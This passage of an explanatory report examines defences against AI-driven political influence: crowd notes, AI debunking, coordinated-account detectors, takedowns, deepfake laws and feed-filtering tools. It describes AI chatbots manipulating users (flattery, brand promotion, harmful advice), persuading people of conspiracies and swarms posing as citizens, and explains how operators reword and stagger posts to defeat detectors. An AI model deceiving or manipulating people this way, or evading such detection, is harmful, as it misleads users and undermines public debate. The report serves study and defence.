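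Suppose 90 raters come from one side (f<sub>u</sub> = 1) and 10 from the other (f<sub>u</sub> = −1). A helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one counts as 0, and μ is 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out differences in how generous raters are and a correction that makes the estimates more cautious.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the larger side | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
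| Helpful ratings from the smaller side | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Simple average | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Slant, f<sub>n</sub> | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, i<sub>n</sub> | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Does the note appear? | No | Yes |

Note A wins a simple vote but fails here because all its support comes from one side. This rule stops a majority from using notes against the minority, and no official decides what is true. But the rule tests for agreement rather than accuracy, so if Note A is correct and the smaller side rejects it, the false post stays uncorrected. The system therefore works worst on the most divisive claims, which political campaigns have good reason to use.

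Collecting enough ratings from both sides also takes time. Researchers have generally found that people share a post much less once a note appears, but that most proposed notes never appear and many of the rest appear after most of the post's viewers have already seen it. If a post has already had 80% of the views it would get, and a note halves the remaining views, the total falls by only 10%.

AI could speed up the drafting of crowd notes, but it also gives attackers a way to manipulate them. An attacker could run accounts that rate like typical members of each side for months, then have them all approve one misleading note. The software would count this as agreement between opponents, so crowd notes depend on the same checks against fake accounts as the rest of the platform. They also cannot correct what a chatbot says in a private conversation, and they do little about a one-sided argument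 in which every sentence is true.

### Corrections from an AI

AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had a chatbot respond to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Orchinik and Rand cite the experiment as an example of beneficial AI persuasion. The later experiment by Boissin and colleagues also reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

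These results undermine the idea that evidence cannot persuade people who believe conspiracy theories. They also support one of the main arguments against restriction, that the remedy for bad speech is better speech. But each conversation deals with only one belief, and *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found no lasting improvement in people's ability to judge claims for themselves. Committed believers may also never open a chatbot designed to change their minds.

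The technique also doesn't favour the truth by itself. According to Fan and colleagues, Costello and others reported in a 2026 paper that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Chatbots without careful instructions can be poor at debunking. Rieger and Haim describe tests in which GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral often gave generic or repetitive replies, or made things up. And people who learn to discount AI arguments will discount AI debunking as well, since Costello and colleagues found that people who distrusted AI were less persuaded.

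### Defensive agents and state propaganda

A defender could also send AI agents to reply to harmful posts instead of waiting for people to ask, but the field evidence is discouraging. Rieger and Haim report that, in an experiment with 2,664 users on X, generic human-written warnings about the consequences of hate speech reduced later hate speech. Replies that a language model tailored to each post did not, and they sometimes increased hateful posts in the short term. The experiment concerned hate speech rather than political persuasion, but it gives reason not to assume that an AI that persuades people in voluntary conversations will also persuade strangers it interrupts.

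Rieger and Haim find more promise in AI that helps people write their own replies. It can supply facts, suggest wording and help them cope with abuse afterwards. People who write such replies worry that an AI speaking for them would make their replies less genuine.

Schroeder and colleagues consider using defensive agents against AI swarms, but call them "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use them to drown out dissent or promote itself. They would accept the agents only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and a clear label on every message. The agents should reply only where someone has detected and verified manipulation, because flooding a platform with corrections would bury human voices just as a hostile swarm does.

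These conditions put honest defenders at a disadvantage. Outrage and fear spread more easily than careful corrections, and defenders who follow the rules can't impersonate people or exploit their emotions. Openness is also a disadvantage. Rieger and Haim cite experiments in which people were more willing to engage with AI-written counter-speech when its origin was hidden, so a government under pressure to show results would be tempted to drop the label.

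A defence that hid its source would become manipulation, even if every message were true. A ministry that used a thousand invented citizens to praise a vaccine would be running a swarm of its own. A signed statement from the same ministry deceives nobody about its source, and people can discount it as they would a statement from any interested party. American courts generally allow governments to express their own views.

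Warnings are harder to judge when a government issues them openly but is selective about what it warns against. Suppose a government warns the public that foreign accounts will soon claim a new dam is unsafe. If the dam is sound, the warning protects people from a lie. If engineers have found cracks, the warning prepares people to dismiss a true report as foreign propaganda, and nothing in inoculation theory suggests it would work less well. Official warnings about particular claims are therefore much more dangerous than official lessons about manipulation techniques. Roozenbeek and colleagues used fictional, non-political examples in their videos partly to avoid any appearance of bias. Even a lesson about techniques can be partisan in its timing, for instance if a government campaigns against fearmongering just as its critics warn of a real danger.

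A fair test of a warning is whether it also applies to the people who issue it. Orchinik and Rand's notice passes, because it would make users as wary of their own government's chatbot as of a foreign one. A notice that mentioned only foreign chatbots would leave out domestic political elites, who Schroeder and colleagues observe are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. Rieger and Haim want those who use AI counter-speech at least to disclose its authorship and treat social groups equally, with public rules about who may use it and when. Giving counter-speech to a body that ministers cannot direct would help, provided outsiders could check which campaigns it did and didn't answer.

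## Removing posts and accounts

In a takedown, a platform deletes a post or closes an account, either by its own choice or under a legal order. Unlike a warning or correction, a takedown removes the original message. How much this threatens free speech depends on the reason for the removal.

Suppose the AI-run account from the earlier example, which claims that a city's tap water is contaminated, also posts a fake nude image of the woman who runs the water company. The platform could delete the claim because it is false. It could close the account because its operator runs it and 500 others under invented names. Or it could delete the image because it harms the woman it depicts.

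Someone must judge whether the claim is true before deleting it, but closing the account only requires evidence about who controls it. Deleting the image depends on its content, but only on whether it shows a real person who did not consent, which the person shown can answer.

### How detectors find coordinated accounts

A fake account often looks ordinary on its own, so investigators compare accounts with one another. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) spells out their assumption that real users normally show some individuality in what they do online. Fifty strangers may all dislike a tax bill, but they are unlikely to keep posting the same link within minutes of each other.

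Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested five detectors on Telegram, a messaging service where public channels broadcast to subscribers. The detectors looked for channels that posted:

- the same text within an hour
- the same link within an hour
- in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict
- similar words within six hours
- similar meanings within six hours, even in different languages.

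To compare meanings, software turns each message into a list of numbers, so that an English post and its Russian translation get similar lists.

News channels cover the same events and so produce many similar posts. To allow for this, the researchers divided the number of matches between two channels by a measure of how much both post:

strength of tie = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. Suppose two campaign channels publish 100 posts each and have 20 matches, while two news channels publish 2,000 each and have 60. The campaign channels' tie is 0.2 and the news channels' tie is only 0.03, even though the news channels have more matches. A channel's final score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

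The researchers added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to real messages from up to 195 channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel as cover, plus one or four posts promoting a fictional story. The researchers therefore knew which channels belonged to the campaign, something investigators on a real platform almost never know.

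The table shows how often a detector gives a randomly chosen campaign channel a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | 1.00 when channels copy each other | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords the message |
| Same link | 1.00 when posts share a link | No use when they don't |
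| Timing | 0.95–0.97 when channels post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 for reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague stories without them |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day, even across languages | 0.87–0.94 at one vague post a day |

An operator with a language model can reword posts, stagger them and drop the links with almost no effort, which defeats the first three detectors. Meaning is harder to disguise because a campaign has to repeat its message in some form, but an operator can post less often. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, despite the seemingly good score of 0.87 to 0.94. The rest were real channels that relay the same news agencies.

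Lowering the threshold to catch these quiet campaigns produced many false positives, spread unevenly across groups of channels. When the researchers set the meaning detector to catch 80% of the channels in the quietest and most varied campaign, it wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The word detector had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. The percentages are rough because there were only eight Israeli channels. Still, a platform that relied on either detector could unintentionally silence one side of a war more than the other.

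Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote every channel's posts. All five detectors failed there, largely because the ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. Real channels could also become more alike as more people let AI write their posts. Some simulated channels picked up the campaign's story and repeated it in their own words, and the detector wrongly flagged some of these. People persuaded by a campaign can therefore look like part of it, and closing their accounts would punish them for an opinion.

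Real operators could be harder to catch than these invented ones, whose channels had only two weeks of history. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts already vary their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities, and proposes looking for changes in how an account behaves. That might expose an old account bought by an operator, but it might also flag someone who has just become interested in politics. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests overstate how well bot detectors work by comparing bots with randomly chosen users instead of very active real people, and that detectors often fail as bot personas evolve.

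Platforms can see data that outside researchers lack, such as devices, internet addresses and phone numbers, which may connect a thousand accounts even if their posts have nothing in common. This is better evidence of a common operator than similar posts are, because people who merely share an opinion may also write similar posts.

### When most removals are mistakes

Even an accurate detector can make more wrong removals than right ones if fake accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 1% of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of real users. The platform removes 900,000 of its 1 million fakes, but also 990,000 of its 99 million real users, so only 48% of its removals are right. In the earlier illustration, a detector no better than this one was wrong in fewer than one removal in five because fakes were about five times as common.

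Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. At 5%, 83% of the accounts the same detector flagged would be fake. But many fake accounts exist to send spam or run scams. If accounts in AI influence campaigns made up only 0.1% of daily users, a detector that looked for them with the same error rates would be right about 8% of the accounts it flagged.

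One way platforms can reduce the damage is to let people appeal. Suppose half of the people removed by mistake appeal, and reviewers restore 90% of them. That returns 445,500 people and leaves 544,500 locked out. An AI swarm can also appeal, with a plausible letter from every account. If all 900,000 fakes appeal and reviewers wrongly accept 10%, then 90,000 fakes return. Reviewers would also have to read about 1.4 million appeals, which would take about 116,000 hours at five minutes each.

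A platform could instead demand stronger evidence before it acts. With a higher threshold, the detector might catch only 60% of fakes but wrongly flag 0.05% of people. Or the platform could keep the original threshold and challenge flagged accounts before removing any, for example by asking for a phone check or a short live video. The last row of the table shows the result if 95% of the flagged people and 20% of the flagged fakes pass the challenge.

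| | Fakes removed | People removed | Share of removals that are right | Fakes still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 900,000 | 990,000 | 48% | 100,000 |
| Removal with appeals | 810,000 | 544,500 | 60% | 190,000 |
| Higher threshold | 600,000 | 49,500 | 92% | 400,000 |
| Challenge before removal | 720,000 | 49,500 | 94% | 280,000 |

The challenge works best in this example only because most fakes are assumed to fail it. The operator of a fake account can pass X's phone check for about ten cents. If 80% of the flagged fakes passed, the platform would remove only 180,000 of them and still interrupt 990,000 people. Some real users would fail because they lack a suitable phone or a safe way to identify themselves. A higher threshold spares almost all real users but leaves 400,000 fakes in place, so a platform has to decide how many real users it is willing to lose for each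 fake it catches.

Real error rates are hard to find. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta estimates that about one in ten pieces of content it removed was removed by mistake, and that these mistakes made up less than one in a thousand of all pieces posted. The second figure sounds much more reassuring because it measures the same errors against everything posted. Neither figure covers accounts. Meta acted against about 1.8 billion fake Facebook accounts in the second half of 2025, so if only one in a thousand of those decisions was wrong, the errors affected about 1.8 million accounts.

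### What happened after Twitter removed 70,000 accounts

The best-studied mass removal began on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, when Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. A 2024 *Nature* article by McCabe and colleagues used data on more than 500,000 users to examine what followed. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, report that links to misinformation quickly fell as a share of all posts. The removed accounts could no longer post such links, their followers reshared fewer of them, and other frequent sharers of false claims, including supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory, left Twitter voluntarily.

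This is good evidence that removing accounts can reduce the volume of misinformation on a platform. McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate by how much, because the attack and the news coverage of it were also changing what people posted. They also did not measure what people believed or what they posted on other platforms. Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, praised the study's methods but told Miller and Hendrix that a rise on platforms such as Telegram and Gab might have offset the fall on Twitter.

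Researchers disagree about how common this migration is. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) reviews studies in which banned users moved to less regulated sites and became more toxic, and others in which bans reduced both activity and toxicity. It also follows 1,778 Twitter accounts whose owners had answered a survey around the 2020 election. Before the removals, 16 of these accounts had linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler, three alternative platforms. Afterwards 23 did, and only two shared such links more than ten times. But counting links on Twitter would miss anyone who left Twitter altogether. By the last round of data collection, 443 of the accounts were no longer active, and the inactive accounts were more likely to belong to conservatives.

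Buntain and Snegovaya also estimated the daily political slant of the news that 793 of these users shared. Right after the removals, it became more extreme by about the difference in slant between the *Washington Post* and the more left-wing *HuffPost*. Within a few weeks it returned to its earlier level and kept moving towards the centre. Reddit users matched on earlier news sharing did not follow this pattern, which suggests that something specific to Twitter caused it. The researchers do not claim to have proved that the removals caused the change, and the news people share is only a rough guide to their opinions.

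Removing a group's main accounts does not necessarily break up the group. *Subdued but Unbroken* examined more than 12 million tweets by about 9,000 supporters of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group that Twitter banned in 2018. The ban had little effect on how closely connected the supporters were, and may have led them to seek wider contacts. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccine posts from the community around Trump fell sharply after January 2021, with the odds 86% lower than earlier data predicted. As the title suggests, this drop in one community's posts did not solve Twitter's wider moderation problem.

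All these studies concern real people with followers, and most of these people could not easily start again. An AI swarm's operator can replace a closed account for a few cents, but replacing its audience costs more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that engagement depended more on the popularity of the accounts that posted the material than on the use of AI. A takedown therefore hurts an operator most when the account has gathered followers over months, and hardly at all when the account is new.

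### What AI companies and platforms report

AI companies can close the accounts that influence operations use to write their material, and OpenAI has published several reports on this. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China. One posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement. In August, OpenAI banned Russian users who were promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from other people's work. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) puts the operation's Telegram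 channels at 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though its typical social media posts had few views.

Platforms report similar operations. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes Meta's removal of 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that had attracted thousands of followers, some by posing as everyday Americans. X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. The number of accounts is a poor measure of influence, since 200,000 accounts that only follow one another may reach fewer people than 35 convincing ones.

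The reports count accounts, views and followers, but don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Low reach is some evidence of low influence, but companies can only report the operations they find, and clumsy ones are easier to find. Changing minds may also not be the aim. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), two Clemson University researchers discuss a study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They tracked the stories through social media and into Google searches to measure what people were talking about, whether or not people believed the stories.

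The strongest practical argument for removal is speed. A correction usually arrives after most people have seen a post, whereas closing a network stops all its future posts without anyone having to check each one. Removal also makes sense against repeat offenders, who don't intend to change after a warning. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that came back after an earlier ban. A Chinese group had prepared for bans by studying how Facebook enforces its rules, setting up backup accounts and keeping its accounts' activities separate so that Facebook would not connect them.

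Such operators can also change tools. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for these operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, where no company can ban them. A story can also persist after the post that started it is removed. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Deleting the video from every social network would not by itself have corrected those tools' answers.

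These reports also give the companies power over a political debate in which they have a stake. OpenAI needs data centres, and in June it exposed covert opponents of them. The company called the debate legitimate and the public's worries about energy prices real, but a local campaigner who opposes a data centre could now face accusations of working for China. Outside researchers should be able to check the evidence, especially since, as Jackson and Hendrix point out, the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations.

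### American laws against election deepfakes

Several American states have tried to ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates. These laws are content-based because they target what a video or recording shows. Judges who have considered their merits have mostly ruled against them.

California passed two laws on election deepfakes. The first would have required large platforms to remove them within 72 hours of a report, according to the Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 after X, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and others challenged it. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Later that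 month he struck down the second law, which applied to people who distributed deepfakes, because it violated the First Amendment. The state had exempted labelled parody, but he wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

Hawaii's law covered realistic fakes that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot measure, from February of each election year until the vote. It punished anyone who, by distributing one, recklessly risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. A fake was lawful if it carried a disclaimer, but in a video the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any others. The Babylon Bee sued together with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's governor, Josh Green.

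In *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest. Hawaii's law on election fakes failed because the state had not used the least restrictive means, or shown that its existing laws were inadequate, before "resorting to the drastic step of restricting speech". The judge also saw that a law that looks neutral could favour one side in practice, since candidates will sue only over fakes that hurt them.

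Minnesota's law remains in force, although the courts have not decided whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks it can lose the office. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged the law with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his fake video of Kamala Harris without the parody label. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). Kohls labelled his videos, so the law did not cover them. Franson had waited 16 months to sue and had voted for the law.

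X brought its own challenge, but a judge rejected its early request for a ruling because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by Kohls and Franson's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, reports that the court in their case threw out an expert declaration in Minnesota's defence because it contained citations that an AI had made up.

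The Hawaii ruling makes the evidence on milder measures legally relevant, because the better those measures work, the harder it is for a state to justify a ban. These laws would also miss most AI persuasion because they cover only depictions of people. They wouldn't apply to a chatbot that uses true facts to persuade, or to a swarm that posts opinions as text.

### Fakes with an identifiable victim

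Laws against fake nude images have attracted much broader support. In May 2026, Minnesota banned AI "nudification", which turns ordinary pictures of people into fake nudes, by a legislative vote of 197 to 1. Elon Musk's company xAI sued five days before the ban took effect and has twice failed to get it suspended, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. Because that ruling was about delay, the ban may still face a serious First Amendment test. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours if the person shown reports that they did not consent.

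A similar EU ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is in the AI Act alongside the ban on manipulative techniques. It applies to the AI tool, so authorities can act before anyone has made or posted an image.

These rules are easier to defend than bans on political deepfakes because the victim is a particular person, the harm does not depend on anyone's politics, and the victim's consent usually determines whether a post should be removed. They still need safeguards, since a politician could report an embarrassing but genuine picture as a fake. They also offer little protection against political manipulation. If a government extended them to "harm to democracy", they would no longer be narrow, because there would be no particular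 victim whose consent could be checked.

### Europe's Digital Services Act

The EU relies mainly on the Digital Services Act to counter political manipulation. The act regulates how platforms manage risk. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts and automated manipulation. They must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks, and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

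The act does not make false statements illegal, and it bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post. When a platform deletes a post or closes an account, it must normally give the user a reason. The user then has at least six months to appeal to the platform for free, and the platform may not rely on software alone to decide the appeal. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body, but that body cannot force the platform to comply.

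Critics object that "public debate" is a vague thing to protect, and that a company facing a large fine may delete lawful posts to be safe. The act's defenders answer that a platform can reduce risk by finding fake accounts or changing its ranking software, without judging opinions. The act permits either approach, so its effect on speech depends largely on how the Commission enforces it.

Enforcement has already caused a dispute between Europe and the United States. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The Commission then opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of risks to the election. A year later it issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for misleading users with paid "verified" badges,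 keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. American officials called the fine an attack on free speech. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country: Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

All three violations behind the fine concerned information that users or researchers should have had, including one over badges that made it harder to tell who was genuine. The fine did not punish X for leaving any opinion online. But the Commission also kept open an investigation into X's handling of illegal content and information manipulation, which could bring it much closer to judging what people say. The Romanian case shows how high the stakes can be. If officials overstate what a covert campaign achieved,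 the remedy can damage an election far more than the campaign did.

### Whose speech a removal restricts

Closing fake accounts restricts speech in the broad sense, but it is not censorship if the content played no part in the decision. A company that loses 1,000 fake accounts it was using to oppose a tax bill loses the appearance of 1,000 supporters, but it can still argue under its own name. In a thesis on political bots in European elections, Yardimci (2025) says it is contested whether free expression rights apply to the bots themselves, but the company has its own rights either way.

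Some account holders cannot safely use their own names. An exile might run three accounts so that the police at home cannot get all of them closed at once. A rule against having several accounts would silence that person, but a rule against posing as a crowd of independent people would not. Coordination is not wrong in itself either. If a thousand union members post the same letter, a detector for identical text will flag them, even though each is a real person who chose to post it.

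Real people whom a platform mistakes for fakes suffer the most serious restriction. They lose their audience, their contacts and sometimes years of their writing, and they cannot reply on the platform where others are calling them bots. In the example with 100 million accounts, immediate removal would do this to 990,000 people. Although removing a fake account is easy to justify, whether a removal programme is justified depends on how often it removes real people and how well its appeals process corrects those mistakes.

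Governments could also misuse such a programme. Schroeder and colleagues prefer to target coordination and false identity because nobody then has to decide what is true. They would require platforms to run detectors continuously and open them to public audit, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue. But they warn that governments could use a badly designed requirement to punish selected platforms. Calvet-Bademunt (2026), in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, reports on a study of 12 countries and regions in which governments often used national security or anti-propaganda laws to control what AI models can say. The same governments could call a protest movement a bot network and order a platform to close its accounts.

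An auditor could guard against this by asking the platform for evidence that one operator controls the accounts, and by checking whether the platform's mistakes affect one political group more than others, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend for any detector that compares meanings. If the only evidence is that the accounts agree with one another, the platform should leave them alone.

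## AI assistants that filter feeds or warn their users

AI assistants can protect people one at a time, by moving hostile posts down a feed or warning someone that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. By contrast, when a platform closes an account, the account disappears for every reader, including those who wanted to follow it. An assistant that people choose for themselves does not restrict speech, but whoever controls the assistant can use it to influence them.

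### How a browser tool reorders a feed

Platforms seldom let outsiders change their ranking software. Researchers get round this with browser extensions, small programs that people add to a web browser, which can alter a feed after the platform has sent it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe one they built for X:

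1. When someone opens the "For You" feed, X sends a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepts the batch before the browser displays it and passes it to the researchers' server.
2. A small language model picks out the political posts, which takes about half a second.
3. A larger model, GPT-3.5, checks each political post for eight attitudes and gives it one point for each. The attitudes are dislike of the other party's supporters, reluctance to mix with them, opposition to working with them, rejection of facts that favour them, distrust of people in general, and support for political violence, undemocratic practices or undemocratic candidates.
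4. A post with four or more points counts as hostile. The software multiplies its position in the feed by its score and then by ten, and moves it down by that many places.
5. The browser displays the new order. The whole process adds about three seconds when the feed first opens.

Under this formula, a post in fourth place with five points drops 200 places. The median participant in the experiment saw 94 posts a day, so few participants would have reached it. Reranking this strong comes close to hiding posts. The software deletes nothing, and anyone who keeps scrolling can still find the demoted posts, but people with the calmer feed saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group.

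### The same tool can calm or inflame

The team tested the extension on 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign, and *Science* published the results in November 2025. The extension left every feed unchanged for the first three of the ten days. It then moved hostile posts down in some participants' feeds and, in other participants' feeds, added hostile posts taken from people with the same politics in the study. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed as X had arranged them.

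Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. But the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so either effect could be close to zero.

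People answered short questions about their emotions inside the feed as they scrolled. On a 100-point scale, anger was 5.05 points lower with the calmer feed and 5.13 points higher with the more hostile one, and sadness changed in the same directions. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these effects were probably brief.

Because the effect is symmetric, anyone who takes over a filter that calms people could use it to make them angry. Users might not notice, since 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience on X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. The software also used fewer posts to anger people, inserting about 11 hostile posts a day on average, while the calming version moved down about 85, though many of those were probably too far down the feed for people to have reached anyway.

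Calming people to change how they see their opponents also steers their emotions. Someone who installs a filter for that purpose has chosen this, but a platform that secretly did the same to everyone would be repeating Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' emotions, even if its intentions were good.

This filter has a basic weakness as a defence against AI influence, because it sorts posts by what they express, regardless of who is behind them. It would demote a furious citizen's posts but let through those of a thousand fake accounts that stayed polite and stuck to factual claims.

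Some of the eight attitudes are also ordinary political positions, such as refusing to cooperate with a party one considers dangerous. The four-point threshold protects posts that express only one or two of them. Before any reordering, 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds reached the threshold. A platform that used the filter on everyone would therefore demote a larger share of the political posts Republicans see, and would have to justify that. The difference doesn't prove that the filter is biased, because Republicans' feeds may have contained more posts expressing these attitudes.

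### Five ranking methods over six months

Stray and colleagues used the same technique for longer and on more platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension altered what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned each of the 9,386 participants to an unchanged feed or one of five new ranking methods. The table gives the change in polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties) in standard deviations.

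| Ranking method | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
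| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI expected supporters of both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five methods, polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. How much more warmly people felt towards their own party than the other fell by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Users rated their experience of social media slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

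The platforms would have lost little user time. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The benefits were also very small, although the extension could only change feeds in desktop browsers and most people use social media on their phones. If a whole platform adopted such a method, politicians and journalists might write less hostile posts to keep their audience, but an experiment on scattered individuals cannot test that.

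Neither experiment measured whether a calmer feed makes people harder for an AI campaign to persuade. A change of 0.03 standard deviations would not protect anyone from a chatbot that can move opinions by 12 points. Effects this small are also a reason to worry less about how hostile reranking affects individuals, though a platform could apply a small push to millions of people at once.

### Assistants that watch a conversation

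Other assistants read a chatbot's replies as they arrive and warn the user about manipulation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested one such assistant, an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks at suspicious replies. A separate language model checks each reply for five tricks: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user did not ask about, and giving harmful advice.

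The 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to use one of the five tricks in 10 of its 28 replies. They randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups, and measured how often people followed the recommendations that came with a trick:

- With no help, people followed 71.7% of them.
- With a briefing on the tricks beforehand, they followed 60.0%, or 59.3% if they also practised writing a manipulative message.
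- With alerts they could dismiss, they followed 53.7%.
- With alerts that required a written reply before they could continue, they followed 63.0%.

Only the dismissible alerts made a statistically significant difference. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than a nearby alternative. Half of the people without help (15 of 30) chose it, compared with 13% of those who had dismissible alerts (4 of 30). These groups are small, so the result needs a larger replication. Alerts that required a written reply had no detectable advantage, and few people would keep a tool that made them answer every alert.

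Participants could also flag any reply they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the alerts did not increase flagging. Those who had alerts may have seen no need to flag replies they had just been warned about. Still, the alerts changed people's decisions without any sign that they had learned to recognise manipulation, so they would probably lose the protection if the alerts stopped.

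The assistant also gave too many alerts. In the group with dismissible alerts, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 manipulative replies and flagged 4.1 of the 18 others, so about a third of its alerts were for replies that weren't meant to be manipulative. Most of these alerts were probably mistakes, because two people who checked a sample of the supposedly clean replies each found a trick in only 2% of them.

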